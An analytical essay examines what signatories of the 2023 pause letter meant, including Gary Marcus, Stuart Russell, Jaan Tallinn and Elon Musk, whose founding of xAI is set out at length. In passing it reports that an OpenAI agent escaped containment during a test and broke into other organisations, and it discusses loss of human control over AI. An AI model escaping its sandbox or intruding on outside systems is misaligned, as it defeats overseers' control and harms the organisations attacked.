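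Rempel Garner took the idea to the House of Commons in April 2023. In a speech that she published as *AI is changing at warp speed. Government is crawling along behind*, she asked Parliament to shelve the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the AI part of Bill C-27. Bengio had praised the bill for leaving details to regulations that officials could change quickly. Rempel Garner objected to this because it would move decisions out of public view and into the hands of a few regulators. She also mentioned a newer proposal by Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel for an international AI agency, which she likened to the body that sets rules for civil aviation.

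### The harms he expected

Most of the dangers Marcus described in 2023 concerned people using systems that already existed. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* he drew on a new report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, said language models could make phishing and online fraud faster, more convincing and much larger in scale. He feared above all that language models would flood politics with misinformation. In an interview with Marketplace (2023), he worried that digital manipulation would make the 2024 American election a "train wreck".

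Marcus also described more extreme scenarios. He wrote that mass propaganda combined with terrorism might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19, and that "many, many people could die". In June he told the Taipei Times (2023) that such a war might begin if someone used AI to manipulate financial markets, Americans wrongly blamed Russia, and the two countries escalated. He admitted that nobody knew how likely these scenarios were.

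But Marcus was not very worried about extinction. He said the threat might be "overblown" because the scenarios were not concrete, and he refused to sign the May statement on extinction risk that Altman and hundreds of others had endorsed. He asked why they were working on AI at all if they really believed it. His decisions to sign the pause letter but not the extinction statement, made within about two months of each other, are better evidence of his motives than anything he said about them later, because they date from the time itself.

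Marcus's warning about the election has held up worst and, like Bengio's similar one, now looks exaggerated. His fear of cybercrime has held up well. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. His concern about careless companies also has support, since OpenAI failed to contain its own models during a test. The war and the pandemic he called possible have not happened, but he gave no date for them, so this is weak evidence for or against him.

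In a June 2026 post on X, Marcus (2026) claimed that "essentially every warning" of this kind he had issued had come true, but the 2024 election is a clear exception.

### Can AI be both overrated and dangerous?

Critics have long suspected that Marcus contradicts himself when he says that language models are poor and also that they could tear society apart, since models capable of that would have to be better than he says.

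Marcus argued in March 2023 that harm depends less on how intelligent a system is than on how much power it has, which usually depends on what it can access. "In principle, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world," he wrote. He called the near-term danger "MAI risk", for *mediocre AI*, meaning unreliable AI that huge numbers of people use and that companies connect to other software. His example was Adept, a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any program.

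A hypothetical example shows why this is coherent. A system that makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, and that people use for a million tasks, makes 10,000 serious mistakes. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1% and people then trust it with 100 million tasks, it makes 100,000, ten times as many. Each mistake may also do more harm if the system can now send payments or change files.

Unreliability is also less of a problem for an attacker than for an honest user. A propagandist hardly cares if a program's text is false. A hospital can't use a program that succeeds once in twenty attempts, but a hacker who can run it 50 times without getting caught has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

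The argument is weaker for harms that need expertise. By September 2026, Marcus's list of catastrophes included AI-generated pathogens and attacks that destroy critical infrastructure. A system that can help with those is not mediocre in any ordinary sense, even if it often fails. OpenAI's escaped agent broke into other organisations, which takes considerable skill. Marcus's complaint that developers cannot control these systems fits that episode much better than his complaint that the systems are mediocre.

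Marcus's diagnosis points more naturally to the deployment moratorium than to the letter he signed. If scaling was running out, the next model would be only somewhat better than GPT-4, and a pause on training it would prevent little harm while fraudsters could still buy access to GPT-4. Marcus did think the next model would make matters worse. In the April essay he wrote that critics of language models surely couldn't think "building GPT-5 is all that great an idea", since it would be a more powerful version of something that had already caused problems. So he held a mild form of the forecast reading, about ordinary harms. He also had less to lose from a pause than most people in the field, because he expected little scientific benefit from larger language models.

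OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The next month, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025), an essay in The New York Times, contrasted the model with the hopes Altman had encouraged for it. This contrast would have embarrassed a signatory who had warned of superintelligence in GPT-5, but Marcus could treat it as confirmation of a case he had already made. In February, he had argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that investors had spent about half a trillion dollars on scaling without getting AGI.

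Developers have since made far more capable systems that are still built around language models. Marcus can reply that they did so by adding other techniques, so pure scaling still failed. That reply supports the narrow claim he made in 2025 better than it supports his description of language models as an off-ramp.

### What he wants to pause now

Marcus has continued to make both arguments. In 2024 he published *Taming Silicon Valley*, a book about regulating AI, and discussed it on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology. In the description of the episode, *‘We Have to Get It Right’*, Harris and Raskin place him among those who think the technology is "about to hit a wall". In the spring of 2026 he wrote for Fortune about why AI would not take people's jobs yet and, with two co-authors, about the lack of a good test for the country's 1,200 AI bills.

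His comments that year were mostly about what a future pause should cover. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Marcus (2026) opposed it in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. He thought the United States might need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, and certainly needed an AI agency, as he had told the Senate in 2023. But he argued that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI would guarantee that America fell behind, and that the bill neglected current harms.

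Marcus preferred wording by Aguirre, under which developers could build systems of greater "intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority that they could control them. This is close to the main rule of the 2023 letter, and it has the same problem Marcus noticed the day he signed. An authority would have to decide which systems exceeded the present ones in intelligence, generality and autonomy combined, which is harder to measure than size. In the same post, he called the Sanders-Casar bill naive about benchmarks.

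It is unclear whether Marcus signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. He could have done so without contradicting himself, because the ban it calls for is conditional rather than permanent. He might equally have declined because he did not think superintelligence was close.

Six days after criticising the bill, Marcus (2026) called in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* for a pause on "building (or at least deploying)" AI that people cannot trust. This went further than his position in February 2023, when he wanted research to continue and only wide release to stop. He kept that position as a fallback in the bracketed words, but his first choice now resembles FLI's. He wrote that leading laboratories had admitted they had no solution, and that he had lost faith in the government, which is why he turned to a consumer boycott.

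Marcus has changed the scope of the pause he wants more than his reasons for it. He still thought extinction unlikely, reasoning that people are too widely spread and too resilient for machines to kill them all, but he considered a dystopia likely. He insisted that the trouble with current machines was that they were too unreliable for the power that companies were giving them, not that they were "too smart".

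Marcus now wants developers to make determinism their "central mission". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, and he pointed out that no search engine or route planner had ever unexpectedly broken out of a sandbox. But those programs are also incapable of doing so. Developers can make a language model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next word, but it will then repeat the same mistakes every time. Marcus needs software that reliably follows instructions, which is much harder to build. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported in October that, until someone builds it, he expects people to die. He does not think the White House's safety framework will prevent this.

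## What other signatories said they meant

Marcus partly disagreed with the letter but signed it because he wanted a coalition. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found a similar attitude among signatories who rarely appeared in the newspapers. They were students at MIT, where Tegmark teaches, and did the study for a course that spring.

### Thirty-seven early signatories

Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Of these 143 people, 37 contributed, and 21 of those agreed to be interviewed. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. Each read and approved how the paper presented their views.

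Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe anyone who signed expected one. Some did want one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". But Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read all of the letter's 600 or so words.

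They signed anyway because they all thought AI development was moving too fast, and each wanted to reach a particular audience. Reiner hoped the letter would give "some cover" to companies that wanted to be careful. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of regulators, since he believed a thousand signatures alone would change nothing. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to catch the public's attention.

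Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority of interviewees did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Most brought up job losses. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and more convincing, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who screen disturbing content for technology companies. Several interviewees compared AI unfavourably with older kinds of engineering. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), pointed out that an engineer with a new way of building bridges doesn't build one and let the public try it.

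A few did share the letter's concern with human survival. James Koppel, who researches programming tools, thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Of the people named in the study, he comes closest to reading the letter as a forecast of disaster, though his 1% rule doesn't require him to expect one.

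Respondents rated statements about whether AGI would arrive within a lifetime, whether a moratorium was necessary, and whether accidents worried them more than malice. None of the statements was about GPT-4's successor, so it is unknown how many of the 37 feared the next model in particular.

The sample is also too small to support many conclusions about more than 30,000 people. Even a random sample of 37 would have had a 15% chance of including nobody from a group that made up one signatory in twenty. Struckman and Kupiec instead wrote to early signatories, many of whom FLI had approached personally, and about three-quarters of those they contacted did not contribute. People who felt that the press had misrepresented them may have been more eager to reply than people who were happy with the letter.

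Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already fairly clear that no laboratory would stop, so "I never expected a pause" is a little less convincing than it would have been in March. But the interviews are good evidence about the signatories' fears, because nobody could yet adjust their account to fit how the next models behaved.

### Stuart Russell on present and future systems

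The experts FLI consulted about the draft had more influence on it than the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. One was Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. On 7 April, in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), he said that language models posed "real risks" but not "apocalyptic" ones, and cited as an example the suicide that FLI also mentioned in its FAQ. He said nobody understood how the models worked, so developers could only tell them "bad dog" or "good dog" and hope. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 29% better than its predecessor at avoiding forbidden answers, but Russell thought this was still a very long way from perfect.

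He then said "the real reason" for the request was that companies should take sensible precautions before they deploy a system that will affect millions of people. This is clearly the oversight reading, but it doesn't quite match the letter, in which FLI asked for a halt to training but not to deployment. On a World Economic Forum podcast later that year, Russell complained of "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter" and described a pause on the "development and release" of stronger models so that regulation could catch up.

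Russell's gravest fears were about later systems. He told Science Friday that existing models did not threaten human control, as far as anyone knew, because they seemed poor at planning. But in a Guardian article of 2 April, which Struckman and Kupiec quote, he wrote that it was "hard to say that future releases won't have this ability", which left the possibility open without predicting it. He also said on the radio that he now thought AI might pose a major risk to human control sooner than he had previously estimated.

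By September 2023, Russell was putting loss of control first. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute collected for the letter's six-month anniversary, he recalled the same warning from Turing that Tegmark had cited. He compared governments before the letter to people who receive an email from approaching aliens and send back an out-of-office reply. He did not mention chatbots or precautions before release. Bengio's emphasis also shifted toward loss of control, though both men had already mentioned this more distant danger in April.

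### Jaan Tallinn's 7 percent

Jaan Tallinn, an FLI founder who had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic in the hope of influencing them, gave a numerical forecast for the next model. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview released on 13 April 2023, he put the risk of a "life ending disaster" at between 1% and 50% for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. His single figure was about 7%, the geometric mean of the two (the square root of 1 × 50). He thought developers could manage five or six more such increases, after which "we are more likely dead than not".

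That conclusion doesn't follow from the 7%. If each increase carries a 7% risk, the chance of surviving six of them is 0.93⁶, or about 65%, and disaster doesn't become more likely than not until the tenth. For that to happen by the sixth, each increase would have to carry a risk of about 11%, which is well within Tallinn's range.

The host, Nathan Labenz, asked whether the world had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4. Tallinn said he was inclined to say no in hindsight, but he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1% beforehand.

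Tallinn put the risk at 7%, so he still expected humanity to survive the next model. Humanity's survival is therefore weak evidence against that figure, but strong evidence against the top of his range. Someone who first thought 1% and 50% were equally likely to be right should give the 50% figure only about an 11% chance after humanity survives three tenfold increases.

Tallinn also explained how FLI came to write the letter. On a call on 21 March, he and his colleagues discussed the many people who had begun to voice alarm, in the press and privately inside the laboratories. They decided to try to create "some kind of common knowledge" of this worry, much like the key goal Tegmark described in September. Tallinn gave the interview about two weeks after the letter appeared, so at least one organiser was already describing it this way by then.

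Unlike Tegmark, Tallinn thought the letter might still bring about an early pause. He said in April that there were "double digit uncertainties both ways", which means he gave a pause at least a 10% chance.

According to Tallinn, the six-month term went in and out of successive drafts, and finally stayed because of the argument that a short pause would show that pausing was possible at all. If the laboratories refused an indefinite pause, people could still say the laboratories would have agreed to six months, but refusing six months would rule out that excuse. On this account, FLI chose the length partly for what a refusal would reveal, and not because anyone had calculated that the work would take that long.

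He conceded that the letter would have been much better with several weeks of drafting. The rush may be why FLI never defined "more powerful than GPT-4". Struckman and Kupiec write that FLI approached hundreds of experts weeks before publication, but if Tallinn has the date of the call right, FLI had only about a week to write the text and collect the first signatures.

The laboratories' silence disappointed Jaan Tallinn. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (28 April 2023), he said that "Plan A", steering AI companies by investing in them, had failed. He now wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

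### Signing on trust

Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and was one of the few heads of AI developers to sign. He wrote on 29 March, as Semafor reported, that he did not agree with everything in the letter but that the speed of the race "is not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk". He was arguing that if the developers really thought their product might end humanity, they were going too fast by their own standards, whether or not they were right about the risk. He wanted everyone to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on".

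Steve Wozniak signed because of who else was signing. Pringle (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I*, quotes him explaining that he is influenced less by what he reads than by "certain people that I trusted", who "were going in this direction". He worried that people who already send spam and steal passwords would now have a more powerful tool, but he wasn't worried about AI itself. Paris reported in the newsletter Disconnect that Wozniak told CNN others had overstated his support for the letter's specific arguments. Wozniak's statement for FLI that September is much fiercer, with phrases such as "out-of-control development" and "terrible harms", but it is still mainly about the "worst actors in our society".

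Marcus signed partly because Wozniak had, and Wozniak partly because people he trusted had. When people sign for reasons like these, a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent judgements about AI.

Harari remembered the letter as a warning about something much larger than spam. In the September collection, he wrote that leading experts had told the world six months earlier that "an alien intelligence is indeed heading our way" from our own laboratories, and that people might lose control of the planet "within a few years". FLI had already asked in the letter about nonhuman minds that might replace us, but gave no timeframe for this. Of the accounts prominent signatories gave that month, Harari's is the closest to a forecast, though he was not talking about the next model either.

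### A letter few supported as written

Later in 2023, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed an online debate about pausing AI among people who all thought the technology was dangerous. Many of them had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Alexander concluded that the letter was a "watered-down compromise" that nobody really supported, and that people had signed it to back one of the positions it compromised between. Some wanted to delay a pause until just before AI became dangerous. Others wanted a pause lasting until regulators were ready, or a complete stop.

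Some signatories did want the pause. Reiner did, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote on 29 March, in a comment under *FLI open letter*, that he had signed the letter and "strongly" supported it. But Miller had earlier suggested banning the research outright, so even he may have seen the letter as a step towards something stricter.

Alexander's debaters and the experts in the interview study were unhappy with the letter for opposite reasons. Vardi, one of the experts, thought it put too much emphasis on doomsday. The debaters took doomsday seriously and thought a six-month pause would do little or nothing to prevent it.

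A letter can attract many signatures even if most signatories are unconvinced by each of its reasons. Suppose it gives five reasons for a pause, and each of 1,000 signatories finds exactly one convincing, with 200 people for each reason. All 1,000 sign, although 80% of them are unconvinced by any given reason. The real signatories' reasons overlapped more than this, but Rosman described the same kind of decision when he told Kupiec that "you don't agree with everything" and "you weigh it up".

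The signatories of a joint letter can mean different things by it, so no one signatory's account settles what the letter claims. For that we have to read the letter itself. It asks about losing control of our civilisation, despite Vardi's impatience with doomsday, and Tallinn's 7% does not make it a forecast. If the signatories shared any view, it was that companies were moving too fast with too few checks. Tallinn, Russell, Mostaque and Vardi all made this complaint, although they disagreed about how bad the result might be.

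This does not fully excuse the signatories. In March 2023 most readers had only the text and the names to go by, and many took the text seriously because of the names. Experts who signed gave authority to everything in the letter, even if they disagreed with almost all of it.

### The researchers FLI cited

Some of the sharpest critics were people whose work FLI had cited to support the letter's opening sentence about "profound risks", and four of them objected publicly within days. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that its priorities benefited FLI's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued in her research that present-day AI could already worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war. She said AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence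 to do that.

Tegmark answered that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. But the sentence is about systems with "human-competitive intelligence", and Dori-Hacohen argued that serious risks do not depend on such intelligence. Mitchell and her co-authors went further and called it imaginary. By Tegmark's own test, FLI should not have cited them for that sentence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI had also cited, had no complaint and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

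Mitchell's co-authors included Timnit Gebru, founder of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender. Their 2021 paper, known as *Stochastic Parrots*, had criticised the rush to build ever larger language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-made media, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the reply that so angered Marcus. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as artists, gig workers and migrants, to have a say.

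Gebru and colleagues claimed that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms", in which they included exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They were right that the letter does not mention exploited workers or stolen data. Their criticism is unfair on synthetic media, since FLI had asked about propaganda and proposed watermarks, which Gebru and colleagues praised.

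They thought FLI was worried about the wrong harms from AI, not that it expected too much harm, so their complaint was nearly the opposite of the later charge of false alarm. They too blamed a race that companies were running for profit.

The Future of Life Institute replied in its FAQ that it was also concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers and the environment. It called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Winfield gave a better answer in some ways in his interview, because he had signed the letter while sharing several of the critics' worries, including the exploited workers and the concentration of wealth. This suggests that some signatories did not see the letter as a distraction from those problems.

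### Aaronson's four questions

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, did not think extreme caution absurd. He wanted a better argument for it. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, put four questions to the signatories:

1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
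3. How would anyone ever know that it was safe to resume?
4. If you were mocking GPT as unimpressive until last week, how can it now be a danger to humanity?

Aaronson noted that Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign, could answer all four consistently. Aaronson was confused by the people who signed while still belittling both the models and the predictions of doom.

The signatories never replied as a group, but several of them addressed the same questions elsewhere. Russell and Winfield, like Aguirre later, compared AI to aviation. The comparison only partly answers the first question, because the United States did not pass its first major aviation law until 1926, more than twenty years after the Wright brothers flew. The history of aviation is therefore a better argument for strict rules than for a halt before the rules exist.

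Aaronson had heard one reason for the length of the pause from a friend who signed the letter despite being sceptical of AI doom. The friend said researchers had begun writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, but GPT-4 made their work obsolete within months. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into a conference. The friend's complaint is serious, though, because if outsiders need longer to examine a model than a company needs to replace it, their findings will always describe a model that has already been replaced.

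The third question got the weakest answers. When Labenz asked Tallinn what would make him comfortable with training a GPT-5, Tallinn said the acceptable risk was not zero, since a comet might hit the Earth anyway, but did not say how much risk he would accept. He hoped developers could learn to test a model at every stage of its training.

Aaronson's fourth question applies best to Marcus, who had already argued that a poor system is dangerous if people give it enough power. The dilemma also doesn't apply to Vardi's worry about phishing. A model that writes more persuasive emails is more useful to fraudsters, even if it is nowhere near superintelligent, so a smarter GPT-5 would not necessarily be safer.

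Aaronson said that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by generative AI might be enough to make him support a pause. Phillip Isola, one of the MIT signatories, told Struckman that many people in technology take this view because consequences are hard to anticipate. Rosman thought it was the wrong approach to AI because, in some possible futures, "you only have one shot at getting something right." Waiting for the first disaster makes sense if it will be small enough to learn from. Aaronson thought it probably would be, since he saw too many gaps in any story that led from training GPT-5 to the death of everyone on Earth. Tallinn, with his 7%, did not think anyone should count on the first disaster being that small.

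## Elon Musk's signature and the founding of xAI

Emad Mostaque was well known as the head of an AI company when he signed the letter. Elon Musk also had an AI company when he signed, but had not announced it. He launched it as xAI less than four months later, and within two years it was training some of the largest models in the world. Many people therefore doubt that he ever wanted a pause.

### From a donation to Grok

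Musk's connection with FLI goes back almost to its beginning. In January 2015 he gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and he served as an outside adviser. Kelly (2023), in *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause in ‘out of control’*, described FLI as "a nonprofit backed by Musk". By then FLI did not depend on his money, because the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin had given it far more in 2021.

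Musk was warning about AI years before the letter. Fortune (2023) quotes a post from August 2017 in which he said AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", and another from that September saying he thought competition between countries over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He was also building AI throughout this period. He had helped found OpenAI in December 2015. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports his later testimony that he did so because he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent. He left OpenAI's board in February 2018 to pursue AI at his car company, Tesla.

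Musk incorporated xAI at least five days before he could have signed the letter, and probably about two weeks before he did. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*, the Nevada filing is dated 9 March 2023 and lists Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, as secretary. Musk can't have signed the final text before 14 March, because it cites the GPT-4 technical report that OpenAI published that day. FLI dated the letter 22 March, and Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported Musk's signature on 29 March. A courtroom note in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's coverage of a trial in 2026, gives the opposite order, stating that he signed "shortly before" he incorporated the company.

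Registering a company takes little money and commits nobody to anything, so Musk's other activities that spring matter more. At the end of February, the news site The Information had reported that he was recruiting researchers for a rival to OpenAI. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* cites an Insider report that he had bought thousands of expensive processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. Business Insider's *Elon Musk was reportedly working on his AI company* (2023) summarises an August report in The New Yorker that, while calling for a pause, Musk was hiring people away from competitors, including OpenAI, and had been in contact with executives at the chip maker Nvidia. The New Yorker attributed the Nvidia contact to an unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation.

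In April, the Financial Times reported that Musk was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX to help fund an AI start-up. Soon afterwards he said he wanted to build "TruthGPT", an AI that seeks the truth about the universe. He launched xAI on 12 July with a team of 12 men, himself included, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was advising the company. Two days later Musk said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

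In early November xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, to a small group of users. In the company's own tests, Grok's model did better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but worse than GPT-4. The letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, which xAI could not yet build, so Musk never broke its terms during the six months.

### Four explanations

In the days after the letter appeared, Musk wrote on Twitter that the leading developers would not heed its warning, but that at least someone had given it.

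Musk gave his first full explanation on 16 June 2023, at a technology conference in Paris. "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be one. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) also reports that he called for strong regulation and warned of "potentially a catastrophic outcome", although he thought a good outcome was more likely. By then he had owned an AI company for three months, and he announced it within the next four weeks.

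On the evening of xAI's launch, Musk explained how the company fitted with the letter in an online discussion with two members of Congress, which NBC San Diego covered in *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*. He said he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but "It doesn't seem like that is realistic." He had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way", by which he meant training it to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He argued that a curious AI would find humanity more interesting than its absence. This reasoning is thin, because a scientist may find mice extremely interesting and still harm them.

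Musk's comments on regulation that evening fit poorly with the letter. According to NBC San Diego, he thought officials should study AI for a few years before starting to supervise it. He also liked the idea of an industry body similar to the Motion Picture Association, through which film studios rate their own films. FLI had wanted governments to act much sooner. Musk also expected AI smarter than any human at anything within five or six years, so three years of study would have left regulators only two or three in which to act.

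In November 2023, the month xAI released Grok, Musk said he had signed the letter knowing it was futile. He had given the same explanation less emphatically in June.

Musk gave his fourth explanation under cross-examination. In 2024 he had sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the non-profit purpose for which he had donated $38 million. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. OpenAI argued that he had sued to help his own company, and it had used the pause letter to support that argument in its counterclaims a year earlier. OpenAI (2025) alleged that Musk "quietly" created xAI and then, days later, "noisily" supported a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while others caught up. It also alleged that a few weeks afterwards his lawyer demanded confidential documents from OpenAI without revealing that Musk was building a competitor.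 These are a rival's allegations in a lawsuit, though the order of events matches the Nevada filing.

Musk's case also relied on his reputation as someone who put safety before profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours suggesting that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Savitt asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" that hundreds of others had signed. This exchange took place on Thursday, 30 April, his third day of testimony, which Ortutay's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) also covers.

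Musk answered accurately but avoided the question. Savitt had not accused him of breaking a contract, and few of the other signatories had probably registered an AI company that month. His answer also fits poorly with what he had said in 2023. If he signed to put his view on the record, readers had reason to want to know that he was about to compete with the company most affected.

The trial did not settle whether Musk had been sincere. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on 18 May to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The judge had earlier told the lawyers that "despite these risks" Musk was building a company in exactly the same field. Musk had conceded on 29 April that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

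The trial also raised doubts about Altman's honesty, as Musk's lawyer confronted him with testimony from former colleagues and board members that he had been dishonest with them. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) presents the central question as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control.

### Hoffman's criticism and Tegmark's defence

Reid Hoffman, who had already accused the letter's organisers of virtue signalling, criticised Musk on the day xAI launched. He told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a call for a six-month pause while trying to speed up his own effort. Hoffman ran a competing company and had once sat on OpenAI's board, so he had his own reasons to criticise Musk. He also praised Musk as a great entrepreneur with the credentials to advance the technology.

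Musk was asking others to stop something he could not yet do himself, which is not quite the hypocrisy that Hoffman's remark suggests. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, and perhaps Google, while leaving a newcomer free to train anything up to that level. A chief executive in Musk's position could therefore support the pause without hurting his own company.

The pause would not have helped Musk much, however. xAI had no model that clearly matched GPT-4 until it released Grok-2 in August 2024, about 17 months after GPT-4's release. A six-month pause by every laboratory would have cut that gap to 11 months at best. The reduction might have been smaller, since OpenAI said in March 2023 that it was not training GPT-5. FLI had argued in its FAQ, correctly in xAI's case, that six months was too short for others to catch up.

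Tegmark defends Musk by saying that he wanted a pause but had to keep competing. This applies Tegmark's general point, that no company can pause alone, to Musk. Musk said the same in July 2023, but the dates are hard to reconcile with his account. He presented xAI as something he turned to because a pause was unrealistic, yet he incorporated it before FLI had published its request and before any laboratory could refuse. Tegmark could reply that Musk foresaw the refusal, which the Twitter post from the time supports, and so had no reason to wait for it before hiring engineers.

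### Why anyone might sign and then race

The situation Tegmark describes is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective-action problem. Suppose Musk and a rival laboratory each choose whether to pause or race, and the numbers measure how good each outcome is for each of them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Musk pauses | Musk 3, rival 3 | Musk 0, rival 4 |
| Musk races | Musk 4, rival 0 | Musk 1, rival 1 |

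Racing is better for Musk whatever the rival does. He gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The same is true of the rival, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Musk could therefore sincerely prefer a joint pause, sign a letter calling for one, and still build xAI without contradicting himself.

But in the table Musk's favourite outcome is racing alone, so it does not show that he was honest. A player with these preferences would gladly persuade the rival to pause while continuing to race. To represent someone who truly wants everyone to stop, we have to lower Musk's value for racing alone from 4 to 2, so that a joint pause, at 3, becomes his favourite outcome.

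Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. The sincere Musk expects 3q from pausing and 2q + 1 × (1 − q), or 1 + q, from racing, so he should pause only if q is above one half. Musk said he did not think anyone would agree. If he put q at 5%, the sincere Musk would expect 0.15 from pausing and 1.05 from racing, and would race. The strategic Musk, who values racing alone at 4, would expect 0.15 from pausing and 1.15 from racing, and would also race.

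Both would also sign, though the strategic Musk would gain more. Signing has no downside, and a player who is racing benefits from anything that makes the rival more likely to pause. If the letter raised q from 5% to 15%, the sincere Musk's expected result would rise by 0.1 and the strategic Musk's by 0.3.

Musk's decision to sign the letter and then found xAI does not reveal his motive. A sincere signer and an insincere one would have acted differently only if they expected others to stop, and Musk never did. That also makes it harder to argue that he signed to slow his rivals, since he would have expected them to ignore the letter. That explanation works only if Musk thought compliance more likely than he admitted, or hoped the letter would hurt OpenAI in some other way, such as by drawing regulators' attention.

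Other parts of Musk's conduct are better evidence of his motives, because a sincere supporter of a pause and someone who signed for strategic reasons would probably have made different choices.

### What he disclosed and what he offered

Musk's silence about xAI in March 2023 counts against him. Disclosing the company would have made the letter more persuasive, because a founder who says he is about to enter the race but will hold back if the others do gives readers a reason to believe a pause would last. Someone who mainly wanted OpenAI to slow down would keep quiet, since readers who knew about the company would discount his warning.

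Musk's silence about the project could also have an innocent explanation. Founders usually keep their plans private while they are hiring and raising money, and The Information had already reported his recruiting, so the project was not a complete secret. But someone willing to give up some commercial advantage for a pause could have started by disclosing his plans.

Musk also seems never to have offered publicly to halt xAI's training if OpenAI and Google halted theirs. "If I could press pause" is a wish about the whole industry. He could have turned it into an offer about his own company at little risk, since he would have lost nothing if the others refused and got what he said he wanted if they accepted.

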